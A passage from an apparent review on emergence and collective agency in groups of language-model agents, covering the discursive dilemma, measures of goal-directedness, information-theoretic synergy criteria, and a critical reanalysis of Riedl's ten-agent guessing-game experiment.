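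General methods become impractical even sooner for groups of language models. An agent in the naming game with two letters can be in 1,365 memory states, so a group of 24 has about 10^75 possible joint states. Szabo and Teo could stop a simulation when a state recurred because the same state always led to the same next one. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a repeated state would not show that every reachable state had been found. Agents that browse the web and write files have far more possible states than those in the naming game.

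Agents in real use are harder still to study. Kubík's method requires running each agent alone from the same start, but the trading programs in a market belong to rival firms that keep their code secret. On Moltbook, outsiders could not reliably tell which posts people had prompted. Chen makes a similar point about the social sciences, where researchers usually can't impose a change on one group and compare it with another. They have to find two cases that happen to differ in the right way and assume they are otherwise alike.

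Researchers also have no agreed definition to test. Luong finds four main views of emergence in the literature:

- An emergent property is an unexpected property of the whole that no part has. This is so broad that it can include simple sums.
- It must also be undesirable. A flock that protects its members from predators would not qualify.
- It must be impossible to predict by any analysis simpler than running the whole system.
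- It must arise from interactions between the parts but be impossible to derive from the parts individually.

Expectations also change, so an unexpected convention that counts as emergent the first time somebody observes it might not count the tenth time, even though the agents haven't changed. Teo and colleagues say that the lack of consensus on a definition hinders formal methods for understanding and predicting emergent behaviour. A researcher who reports that 24 agents all came to use the letter M avoids this dispute, because the finding holds under any of the four definitions.

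### Has anyone found a collective agent since early 2025?

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, but several of the main experiments on groups of language models came out after that. Later work has changed what is known about emergent capabilities more than what is known about emergent goals.

The forum teams that Wang and colleagues studied in 2026 provide the best evidence of a new capability, but nobody has shown that a group of language models pursues a goal that one could not predict from its members' aims. Akkil and colleagues, for example, did not test whether one of their towns would reach the same result by another route.

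Jørgensen and colleagues give examples that satisfy their definition, such as the actor-critic algorithm. But the actor and the critic are two components of a single learning program, which is not what Hammond and colleagues meant by a group of advanced agents.

Their judgement therefore still stands at the end of 2026, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because hardly any experimenters have tested for group goals. A group of agents with a goal of its own could have taken part in an experiment without anyone noticing.

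### What particular studies are good for

Studies of particular behaviours are worthwhile even without general conditions, because many practical decisions don't depend on whether a group is an agent. A regulator who wants to know whether pricing programs keep prices high can study prices, and high prices harm customers equally whether the sellers form a collective agent or merely react to one another. For this purpose, an exact definition of one behaviour, as Chen and colleagues proposed, is probably more useful than a complete list of emergent states.

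Detailed cases also show where a general theory of collective agency goes wrong. Without them, researchers could judge a criterion only by how reasonable it sounds. For example, a criterion is too loose if it counts two deadlocked threads as an agent, and probably too strict if it excludes a well-run company that changes its plans when its market changes.

The causal framework grew partly out of one such puzzle. A standard test for incentives, applied separately to the actor and the critic, implies that neither has a reason to influence the state of its environment, yet the pair together seems to have one. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the two could also be modelled as a single agent, but did not explain why this was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues developed their account of collective agency to explain this.

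Chen argues that a simulation should reproduce how several phenomena relate to one another and how often they occur, because many different models can reproduce a single phenomenon. The same standard would suit a theory of collective agency, which might have to explain why a group can keep to a convention without having a goal, why a few committed agents can overturn the convention in some models but not others, and why working together helps some teams and harms others.

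A single study can provide this evidence only if others can reanalyse it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, for example, could rebuild the violent town because Emergence AI had published the material they needed.

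## What would make a group an agent?

Philosophers were asking when a group is an agent long before there were groups of language models. Some look at whether the group has beliefs and goals of its own, others at the members' intentions towards one another, and others at how well an observer can predict the group by treating it as an agent. Computer scientists have developed measures based on this last approach, first for single systems and more recently for groups.

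### Beliefs, goals and action

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent, which build on *Group Agency*, the book that he and Philip Pettit published in 2011:

- It has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs.
- It has states that motivate it, which work as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

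An agent acts on its beliefs to pursue its goals. Someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen, for example, goes to the kitchen. A company can do the same. If its official forecast shows falling demand and its board has set a profit target, it cuts production to meet the target. The forecast works as the company's belief even if most employees have never read it.

Economists explain firms, and political scientists explain states, with the same models of rational choice that they use for people. This is List's reply to the objection that a company's "goal" is only shorthand for what its managers want. If we can't explain what a collective does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because they need it to explain what they observe. A group can be an agent even if its members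 disagree about what it should do.

This argument excludes many groups. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing. List also excludes workers who strike together and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because the agents are still the individuals. The agents that preserved their lake in the fishing experiment closely resemble the villagers, so they would probably not count as a group agent either.

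List suggests that group agents are a special kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. A group of language models would run on both social and electronic hardware. List also remarks that researchers who work on multi-agent systems usually study how the agents interact, and less often ask whether the whole system becomes an agent.

### Three reviewers and one release

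If a group has beliefs, they presumably depend on what its members believe, and voting is the obvious way to combine their views. Suppose three AI agents review a program and all accept that the company should release it if and only if the code is both correct and secure.

| | Is the code correct? | Is the code secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
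| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each agent's own views are consistent, because a majority accepts each of the two premises but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A group with these beliefs can't act in line with all of them.

In a court with several judges, one majority can find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant's conduct breached it, while most of the judges find the defendant not liable. Legal scholars had already noticed this problem when List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, called it the "discursive dilemma".

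List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers any rule that turns the members' yes-or-no judgements into judgements for the group, as long as there are at least two members and the questions include P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. They ask for three things:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of judgements, provided each member's own judgements are rational.
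- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets these conditions always gives the group rational judgements. Judgements are rational here if they are complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from those it has accepted).

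The table is enough to prove this for three agents. Let P be "the code is correct" and Q be "the code is secure". Two agents accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two agents accept a proposition, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which proposition they accept. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three.

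If the group accepts all three propositions, it must also accept "P and Q", which follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies both P and Q, but the group has rejected them.

### Ways out of the dilemma

To make rational judgements, a group has to accept some limitation, such as leaving some questions undecided or letting one member decide, as a team of AI agents does when an orchestrator makes the final choice.

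A group could also try to bring its members' views closer together. Majority voting won't introduce inconsistency if the members can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the middle member then agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the group's judgements are as consistent as that member's.

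Another solution is a premise-based rule, which gives up systematicity. The group votes only on whether the code is correct and whether it is secure, then draws the conclusion from the results. In the example, the group releases the program even though two of the three agents oppose this.

A group can even reach a decision that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each condition, so the premise-based rule commits the group to making it.

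The premise-based rule is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose each reviewer answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the code is correct and secure, the premise-based rule releases it about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for a direct vote on release. The direct vote is more cautious when the code is correct but insecure, wrongly releasing it about 7% of the time, compared with 9% under the premise-based rule.

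A premise-based rule also gives members a reason to lie. Agent B thinks the code is correct but doesn't want it released. If B votes that the code is incorrect, the premise that it is correct loses its majority and the group doesn't release it. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove more generally that if a rule accepts every combination of consistent judgements and nobody can manipulate it, it must decide each issue only from the members' views on that issue, which a premise-based rule does not do.

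They also extend the dilemma from yes-or-no questions to quantities, and mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application. In their main example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers multiply to €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging the experts' estimates also gives inconsistent figures.

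Not every group runs into the dilemma often. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more reliable as a group grows, if the members judge independently, are equally accurate, and each have a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and likewise of not guessing too low. The risk of inconsistency then shrinks towards zero, because the median approaches the truth, which is consistent. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Copies of one language model may well be equally accurate, but they are likely to make the same mistakes, so they are not independent.

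A group can also face the dilemma even if it votes on only one question at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions limit how it can consistently vote. A group that acts over a long period therefore needs some way to keep its decisions consistent.

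### A mind of the group's own?

Pettit uses the premise-based rule to argue that some groups have minds of their own. The group's judgements are rational as a set, and nobody can work out its judgement on each question from the members' judgements on that question alone. In the pay example, the group accepts a conclusion that no member accepts.

The group's judgements still depend entirely on its members' judgements. List argues that this dependence is holistic, so working out the group's view on the conclusion may require knowing the members' views on all the premises.

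The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the objection that if members follow the premise-based rule because each wants the group to be consistent, their own aims explain its consistency without needing a group mind. The entry adds that this objection makes strong assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality.

With AI agents, the explanation might be even simpler. A short script could count the votes on each premise and release the program if both pass. The reviewers would not need to want the group to be consistent, or even know that they were in a group. The objection about the members' aims would then fail, but the case for a group mind would also be much weaker, because the consistency would come from the script's author.

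I think the dilemma shows that a group can have a judgement that its members lack, but this is not enough to make the group an agent. The three reviewers and their script have something like beliefs about the code, and they can act by releasing it. It is much less clear that they have a goal. If the release server broke down, the script would not try another way to get the program to its users.

Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how people synchronise their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

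### Acting together without a group mind

Bratman starts from the members. His 2014 book *Shared Agency* deals with what he calls "modest sociality", which, as Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, explains, includes activities such as singing duets and dancing together. In a later lecture, Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out the theory with the example of two people who travel to Boston together:

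- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
- Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. This is what Bratman means by "interlocking" intentions, and it rules out locking the other person in the boot of the car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
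- All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

Bratman claims that these conditions are sufficient for acting together. He doesn't claim that they are necessary, and he allows that people could act together through other psychological mechanisms. The travellers can have quite different reasons for going.

One objection is that neither traveller can intend what both of them do, because each controls only their own actions. Bratman answers that their intentions depend on each other. If I know that you will keep to the plan as long as I do, I can be fairly confident that my intention will lead to our trip, so I can intend the trip as a whole.

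Bratman's account does not require a third mind in addition to the two travellers' minds. He describes his approach as broadly individualistic and sets aside the complications of larger groups. His conditions are therefore for acting together, not for being a group agent in List's sense.

People may be part of a group agent without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a physics student whose studies the United States pays for to help it win the space race. The student contributes to that goal but cares only about a career and a mortgage.

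Most of the AI groups described so far don't clearly meet Bratman's conditions. In the naming game, an agent had no reason to form intentions about any agent except its current partner. The coding teams with a leader and workers come closer, because their members divide a shared task and adjust their plans to one another.

Whether a language model has intentions is debatable, but Bratman characterises intentions largely by the role they play. A plan leaves details open for later, excludes options that conflict with it, and stays in place unless there is a reason to reconsider. A researcher could test whether a written plan plays this role for an AI agent, for example by having one agent announce that it is giving up on the task and checking whether its partner revises its own plan.

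### The intentional stance

As List reports, Dennett counts a system as intentional if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Taking this stance means treating the system as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will act on them. We can predict a volcano better from the "physical stance", using physical laws and causes. For Dennett, a group's decision procedure and its members' intentions don't determine whether it is an agent.

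List agrees that successful prediction is good evidence of agency, but he thinks a system must really have the right kinds of states to be an agent. His view and Dennett's could disagree about a termite colony. An observer can predict much of what the colony does by assuming that it aims to keep its mound cool and intact, so the colony does well on Dennett's test. List's view also requires something in the colony that represents the state of the mound and something that motivates the repairs. The damp clay might partly fill these roles, but it isn't obviously a belief.

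Accounts that judge agency only by prediction also differ from Bratman's about markets. The philosopher John Searle imagined business graduates who each pursue their own profit because they believe that an "invisible hand" will make this benefit humanity. Searle denied that they act collectively, even though each intends to contribute to the same result. On a predictive account, the graduates' reasons don't matter, and the economy might still count as an agent if we could predict its behaviour well by attributing a goal to it.

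### Agent or device?

Dennett's test needs some way to decide when a goal predicts a system well enough. Orseau and colleagues proposed one in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a "device" directly, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal that it pursues. Then they use Bayes' rule to calculate which kind of description the behaviour supports:

P(agent | b) = w_A P_A(b) / [w_A P_A(b) + w_D P_D(b)]

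Here b is the observed behaviour, and w_A and w_D are the observer's prior probabilities for "agent" and "device". P_A(b) is the probability of b averaged over all the goals under consideration, and P_D(b) is its probability averaged over all the device rules.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a robot moves on a grid, and an observer thinks it equally likely to be an agent or a device. An agent would have one of 20 equally likely goals, and a device would follow one of five equally likely rules: always go left, right, up or down, or move at random.

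The robot starts to the left of a charger and moves right five times. Suppose only the goal of reaching the charger predicts these moves, and it does so with certainty. Then P_A(b) is 1/20. But the rule "always go right" also predicts them with certainty, so P_D(b) is about 1/5. The odds are about four to one that the robot is a device.

The observer then starts the robot above the charger as well, and it moves down five times. The same goal predicts all ten moves, so P_A(b) is still 1/20. Random movement is the only device rule that could produce them, and it would do so with a probability of 1 in 4¹⁰. The odds that the robot is an agent are now about 260,000 to one, though the goal predicted the five moves from the first starting point no better than a simple rule did.

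The result depends on what the observer puts on the list. A longer device rule, such as "go right if the charger is on the right, and down if it is below", would also predict all ten moves. An observer who gave that rule much weight would be far less sure.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal improves predictions compared with guessing at random. For a single decision with k options, the idea is

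G = max_β E[log₂ π_β(a | s)] − log₂(1/k)

where s is the situation and a is what the system does. The model π_β predicts that better options are more likely, and β sets how strongly. The formula chooses the β that predicts best, averages over situations, and subtracts the score of a random guess. The result is in bits, and ranges from 0 to log₂ k.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left in half the trials and on its right in the other half. If it always goes to the cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts every choice and G is 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, G is 0.28 bits. If it goes to the right every time out of habit, it finds the cheese half the time, but the goal predicts its choices no better than chance and G is 0.

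Jørgensen and colleagues point out that neither this work nor that of Orseau and colleagues formally considers collective agents. One could try the measure on a group by treating its members' joint choice as a single decision.

Suppose 24 agents each choose between the letters M and Q, and all pick M. A random guess has a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of predicting this. Assuming the group's goal is for everyone to pick the same letter raises the chance to 1 in 2, because only all M or all Q would fit. This improvement gives the group a score of 23 bits out of a possible 24.

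But 24 copies of a model that always picks M would get the same score without ever interacting. Telling the two cases apart requires varying the situation. Suppose half of the games instead reward an even split between the two letters, and the measure defines the goal as earning whichever reward applies. A group that always succeeds then scores about 12.8 bits, while the copies that always pick M score about 1.3.

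This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has run the experiment. The members' own pursuit of points could also explain a high score.

### Doesn't everything maximise something?

A standard objection to defining agency by prediction is that one can always invent a goal that fits a system's behaviour. A rock, for example, could be said to have the goal of staying where it is. Jørgensen and colleagues require an agent's behaviour to vary between settings, which excludes goals under which all outcomes are equally good. Such goals score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure because they predict behaviour no better than chance.

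A goal chosen to fit the observed behaviour is harder to exclude. If an observer watches the mouse that always goes right and gives it the goal of going right, that goal predicts every choice and scores a full bit. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by measuring goal-directedness with respect to chosen variables. If the only permitted goals concern whether the mouse gets the cheese, going right for its own sake doesn't count. In Orseau and colleagues' approach, the observer can give complicated goals a low prior probability.

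These replies work, but in both cases the observer has to decide which goals to take seriously, and observation may not settle the choice. Jørgensen and colleagues note that behaviour generally doesn't reveal a unique reward function, a familiar result from the study of learning programs. For example, if the cheese is always on the warmer side, a mouse that wants warmth behaves exactly like one that wants cheese. A researcher can distinguish these two goals by moving the heater, but there will be other pairs that nobody has thought to distinguish.

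### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that one can only measure a system's agency relative to a frame of reference. They examine four properties that others have proposed as essential to agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal and adapting. They conclude that each depends on the observer's choices.

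Where to draw the boundary is an especially serious problem for groups. On Moltbook, an observer who counts only the AI agents may see a group that responds to outside instructions, while one who also counts the human owners may see a larger group that acts by itself. Similarly, the three code reviewers have a consistent joint judgement only if the script that combines their votes is part of the group.

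Whether a group looks like an agent also depends on how long it is observed and which options the observer counts. A team that changes its methods every month adapts over a year but looks like a fixed mechanism over a day. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a rock scores 0 if staying put is its only option. If the observer also counts rolling uphill as an option, the rock may score well, since it always stays put.

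In *Goal-Directedness Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither a model's behaviour nor its internal states can be used to measure goal-directedness objectively. This is also a problem for List. Looking inside a system for its beliefs avoids relying on behaviour alone, but someone still has to decide which internal states count as beliefs.

I think frame-dependence is less damaging than it first appears. A passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the train or the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the frame should get the same result. For a group of AI agents, researchers should therefore state which agents belong to it, what the group could have done and which goals they considered, preferably before they look at the results. Otherwise they could keep changing the frame until the group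 looked like an agent.

The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has one for agency. But observers with different frames can still test each other's predictions by changing the group's circumstances and watching what it does.

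## Can information theory tell a collective from a collection?

To measure goal-directedness, an observer first has to propose a goal. Without proposing one, a researcher can use information theory to compare how well a group's next state can be predicted from its members separately and from its members together. Riedl and Rosas base a criterion for emergence on this comparison, counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if its parts together carry information about the outcome that they don't carry separately.

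### Mutual information, synergy and redundancy

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. A witness who always reports the toss correctly gives 1 bit of information about it, one who is right 80% of the time gives 0.28 bits, and one who guesses gives none.

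Suppose two members of a group each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the group's next state is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match (an "exclusive-or"). Seeing only one member's bit gives an observer no information about the next state, but seeing both gives 1 bit of information, because the observer can tell whether they match. This information is called synergy because it exists only in the combination.

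In a different group, both members copy the same bit, which is also the group's next state. Each member alone gives 1 bit of information about that state, and the two together still give only 1 bit, so all the information is redundant.

Most groups fall between these extremes. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that members A and B give about Y into four parts:

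I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

I(A; Y), the information A alone provides about Y, must equal the redundancy plus A's unique part, and the same holds for B. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. Many set the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y).

The amount of synergy depends on this choice. Suppose a group acts only if both members vote yes, and each vote is a fair coin toss. The two votes together give 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each vote alone gives 0.31. The "smaller of the two" rule yields 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas apply a different definition to the same case, based on what one could disclose about the pair without revealing anything about either vote, and get 0.31 bits of synergy.

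### A score for whole groups

A full decomposition becomes impractical for six or more members because the number of parts explodes. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, therefore proposed a simpler score, which Riedl later called the practical criterion:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

V is a macro variable, and X_k is the state of member k. The score is how well the group's present state predicts its next state, minus the sum of how well each member's present state alone predicts the group's next state.

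In the exclusive-or group, suppose the members' bits keep changing at random but whether they match stays the same. The group's current state then perfectly predicts its next state, which gives 1 bit, and neither member's bit alone predicts it, so the score is +1. If both members instead hold the same persistent bit, the group's current state still gives 1 bit about its next state, but so does each member's bit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Ten identical members would score −9.

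A negative score doesn't rule out synergy. Suppose each of three members holds two bits. The first bit is the same in all three and persists over time. The second bits change at random, except that the number of ones among them stays even or stays odd. If V records both the shared bit and whether that number is even, its current value gives 2 bits of information about its next value. Each member gives only 1 bit about V's next value, the shared one, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1, even though one bit of V is synergistic. The score is too low because it subtracts the shared bit three times.

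Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct this double counting in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*. Their simplest correction takes the redundancy common to all n members and adds it back n − 1 times. In this example, it adds 2 × 1 bits and raises the score to the correct value, +1. Further corrections deal with information that only some members share.

A positive score doesn't prove that the members interacted, either. Suppose two members each pick a random bit at the start, keep it forever and never affect each other. If V is the sum of their bits, its current value gives 1.5 bits of information about its future value, while each member's state gives 0.5 bits. The score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5, although V only adds up independent bits.

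| Group | Whole predicts | Members predict, added up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, persistent exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 |
| Two members with the same persistent bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 |
| Three members with both kinds of structure | 2 bits | 3 bits | −1 |
| Two members that never interact, V is their sum | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | +0.5 |

### Gliders and flocks

Rosas and colleagues call a macro variable "causally emergent" if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. They proved that a system can have such a variable if and only if the present states of its parts give synergistic information about their joint future. Researchers can therefore test whether a system is capable of emergence without choosing a macro variable. As in Seth's G-emergence, which influenced the theory, "causal" here means predictive unless the data come from interventions.

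In a test of the practical criterion on the Game of Life, two small self-sustaining patterns collided on a board of 15 by 15 cells. The macro variable recorded which kinds of pattern were on the board. It scored 0.58 bits, so it was emergent by this criterion, although nothing on the board was pursuing a goal.

They also simulated flocks of ten birds and used the centre of the flock as the macro variable. The score was positive only when the birds avoided one another moderately. Without avoidance, the flocks were tightest and circled a slowly moving centre in an orderly way. The criterion missed them because each bird provided much the same information about the centre's future position, which made the score negative.

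Synergy is also different from weak emergence. The exclusive-or group's state never changes, so anyone can predict it any number of steps ahead without a simulation. The group has as much synergy as two bits allow, but its future state is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of language models playing a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In each round, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. The guesses have to add up to a target that the agents don't know, and after each round they learn only whether their total was too high or too low. The agents see their own earlier guesses and the feedback, but not the others' guesses or the size of the group.

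On the 2026 project page for the paper, Riedl gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, which is too high. Identical agents will swing between the two forever. To succeed, they have to break the symmetry, for example with five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6. Goldstone and colleagues, who developed the game, had found that groups of people do this by taking on different roles.

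The game is difficult only because a group plays it. A single player who could name any number from 0 to 500 would always find the target within nine guesses by halving the range. Riedl therefore doesn't claim the group can do anything one agent can't.

In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, Riedl chose groups of ten because they seemed to find the game hardest, and ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

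- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt added a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt kept the biography and also told the agent to think about what the others might guess. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to reason about what others think.)

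### Three tests and two shuffles

Riedl converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target, so that a guess of 8 counts as +2.5 if the target is 55. The macro variable was the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target. Because the games were short, Riedl reduced each quantity to two values, high and low, and then ran three tests:

- The practical criterion compares how well the group's error predicts the next error with the sum of what the agents predict individually.
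- The emergence-capacity test takes two agents at a time and measures the synergy in what their present guesses reveal about their next two guesses. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs.
- The triplet test measures how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, called I₃, and how much of this goes beyond what the best pair among them reveals, called G₃.

If three agents all copy one bit, and that bit is also the group's next state, I₃ is 1 and G₃ is 0. If each agent instead has its own random bit, and the next state depends on whether the number of ones is even, both are 1. A high I₃ therefore shows that the agents are closely tied to the next state, and G₃ shows whether that tie depends on all three of them.

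Short games make such measurements unreliable. If someone tosses four unrelated coins ten times each, the results of three will appear to contain, on average, about half a bit of information about the fourth by chance. Riedl used estimates that reduce this bias and compared each game's score with scores from shuffled versions of the same game, which serve as null models.

One shuffle swaps the agents' guesses within each round. The total stays the same, but no agent keeps its identity, so synergy that depends on stable roles should disappear. The other shuffle rearranges the data over time. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own behaviour and breaks the alignment between agents. The appendix instead describes moving short blocks of rounds for all the agents together, which would keep them aligned within a round and mainly disturb the order of events.

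### What Riedl found

The share of groups that hit the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts, but the synergy tests showed differences. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above the shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
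| Groups that individually passed the emergence-capacity test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information from triplets (I₃) above zero | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Extra information beyond pairs (G₃) | Slight (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

Only the groups with the theory-of-mind prompt coordinated stably, in the sense that the guesses of a few agents revealed where the group's error would go next. Riedl describes these groups as integrated, goal-directed units and the others as chaotic. Yet the stable groups had the weakest evidence of synergy on both tests, and a third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair revealed. Riedl concludes that the stability came from alignment between pairs of agents. The explanation is plausible, since the agents react to the same feedback and can't adapt to particular partners. (The project page says that both synergy measures were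 significantly elevated with the theory-of-mind prompt, but the paper's figures point the other way.)

Information theory therefore doesn't rank these groups on a single scale from collection to collective. The groups that behaved most like a unit showed mostly redundancy, while those with the clearest synergy drifted.

Riedl argues that a group needs both synergy and redundancy. Neither predicted success alone, but groups with more of both succeeded more often (p = 0.014). This analysis used only the first ten rounds, because unsuccessful groups play for longer and have more time to develop synergy. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053).

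Riedl also used a separate statistical test for whether agents in the same group differed consistently, for example because some always guessed higher than others. They did so more often with personas and most often with the theory-of-mind prompt. That prompt told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so agents who complemented each other were partly following instructions. But it didn't assign any roles, and the agents still had to work out who would do what without communicating. Testing a prompt that mentioned the other agents but didn't ask for complementary guesses would show how much of the effect depended on that request.

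### How 3.5% became overwhelming evidence

Only 21 of 600 individual groups (3.5%) passed the practical criterion with p below 0.05, fewer than the 30 expected by chance if no group had any synergy. When Riedl pooled the groups, however, the combined p was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Riedl pooled them with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the individual values:

F = −2 Σ_i ln p_i

If there is no effect, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F is about 1,200 for 600 groups. A few extremely small p-values or many slightly low ones can raise F. If 21 groups fell below 0.05 and the other 579 spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.5, F would be about 1,830. The pooled p would then be far below 10⁻¹⁶, even though fewer groups had passed individually than expected by chance.

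The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest a small effect spread over many groups. The median effect supports this, as it was only 0.07 bits after Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the shuffled scores. Nobody could tell with confidence from one game whether that group was a collective.

Pooling also magnifies any flaw in the null model. If the shuffled games differ slightly from the real ones for a reason unrelated to coordination, every p-value shifts a little, and 600 small shifts can add up to a very strong pooled result. The pooled result also depends heavily on p-values that aren't close to 0.05. Among groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, 3.3% passed individually, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but their pooled p was 1.000. If the p-values had been spread evenly, as they should be when there is no effect, a pooled value that close to 1 would almost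 never occur. Redundancy may have pushed the real scores below the shuffled ones, or the shuffled games may have been a poor comparison.

### Synergy without contact

The emergence-capacity test looks stronger, since 32% of all groups passed it individually, but it can report synergy between agents that never interact. Suppose two such agents each always repeat their own random bit. Together they reveal 2 bits about their joint future, one bit each, and both bits seem obviously unique information. The "smaller of the two" rule compares only amounts, so it treats 1 bit as redundant even though the agents reveal different things. The equations then require 1 bit of synergy. Both definitions of redundancy that Riedl used give this answer.

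Whether this affected the results depends on the shuffle. A shuffle that preserved each agent's habits would produce the same false synergy, so the comparison would cancel it out. A shuffle that moved all the agents' rounds together would also break up the habits, so agents that merely had persistent habits could score above the null model.

Riedl's most relevant check replaced the shuffle's simple model of time trends with a simulation of agents that search by halving and don't coordinate. With guesses sorted into three values instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed synergy beyond this baseline (p = 0.025). But when Riedl removed a straight-line time trend instead, the plain and persona groups easily passed the test for synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). Riedl is right to give the simulated baseline more weight, because it is closer to the explanation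 that needs to be ruled out. Still, the two corrections disagree about which groups show synergy, so the evidence for synergy with any particular prompt is weaker than the tiny pooled p-values suggest.

### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt.

| Model | Success with plain / persona / theory-of-mind prompt | Practical criterion, pooled p |
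|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | 0.0002 |

The pooled emergence-capacity test was highly significant for all four models, including the small Llama model, whose groups nearly always failed, mostly by overcorrecting in one direction and then the other. Riedl attributes this to the model's limited ability to reason about others, which fits its even lower success rate with the theory-of-mind prompt. Agents can differ consistently without complementing one another, and Riedl detected differences between agents in 80% to 92% of the small model's groups, so a lack of differences can't explain the failures.

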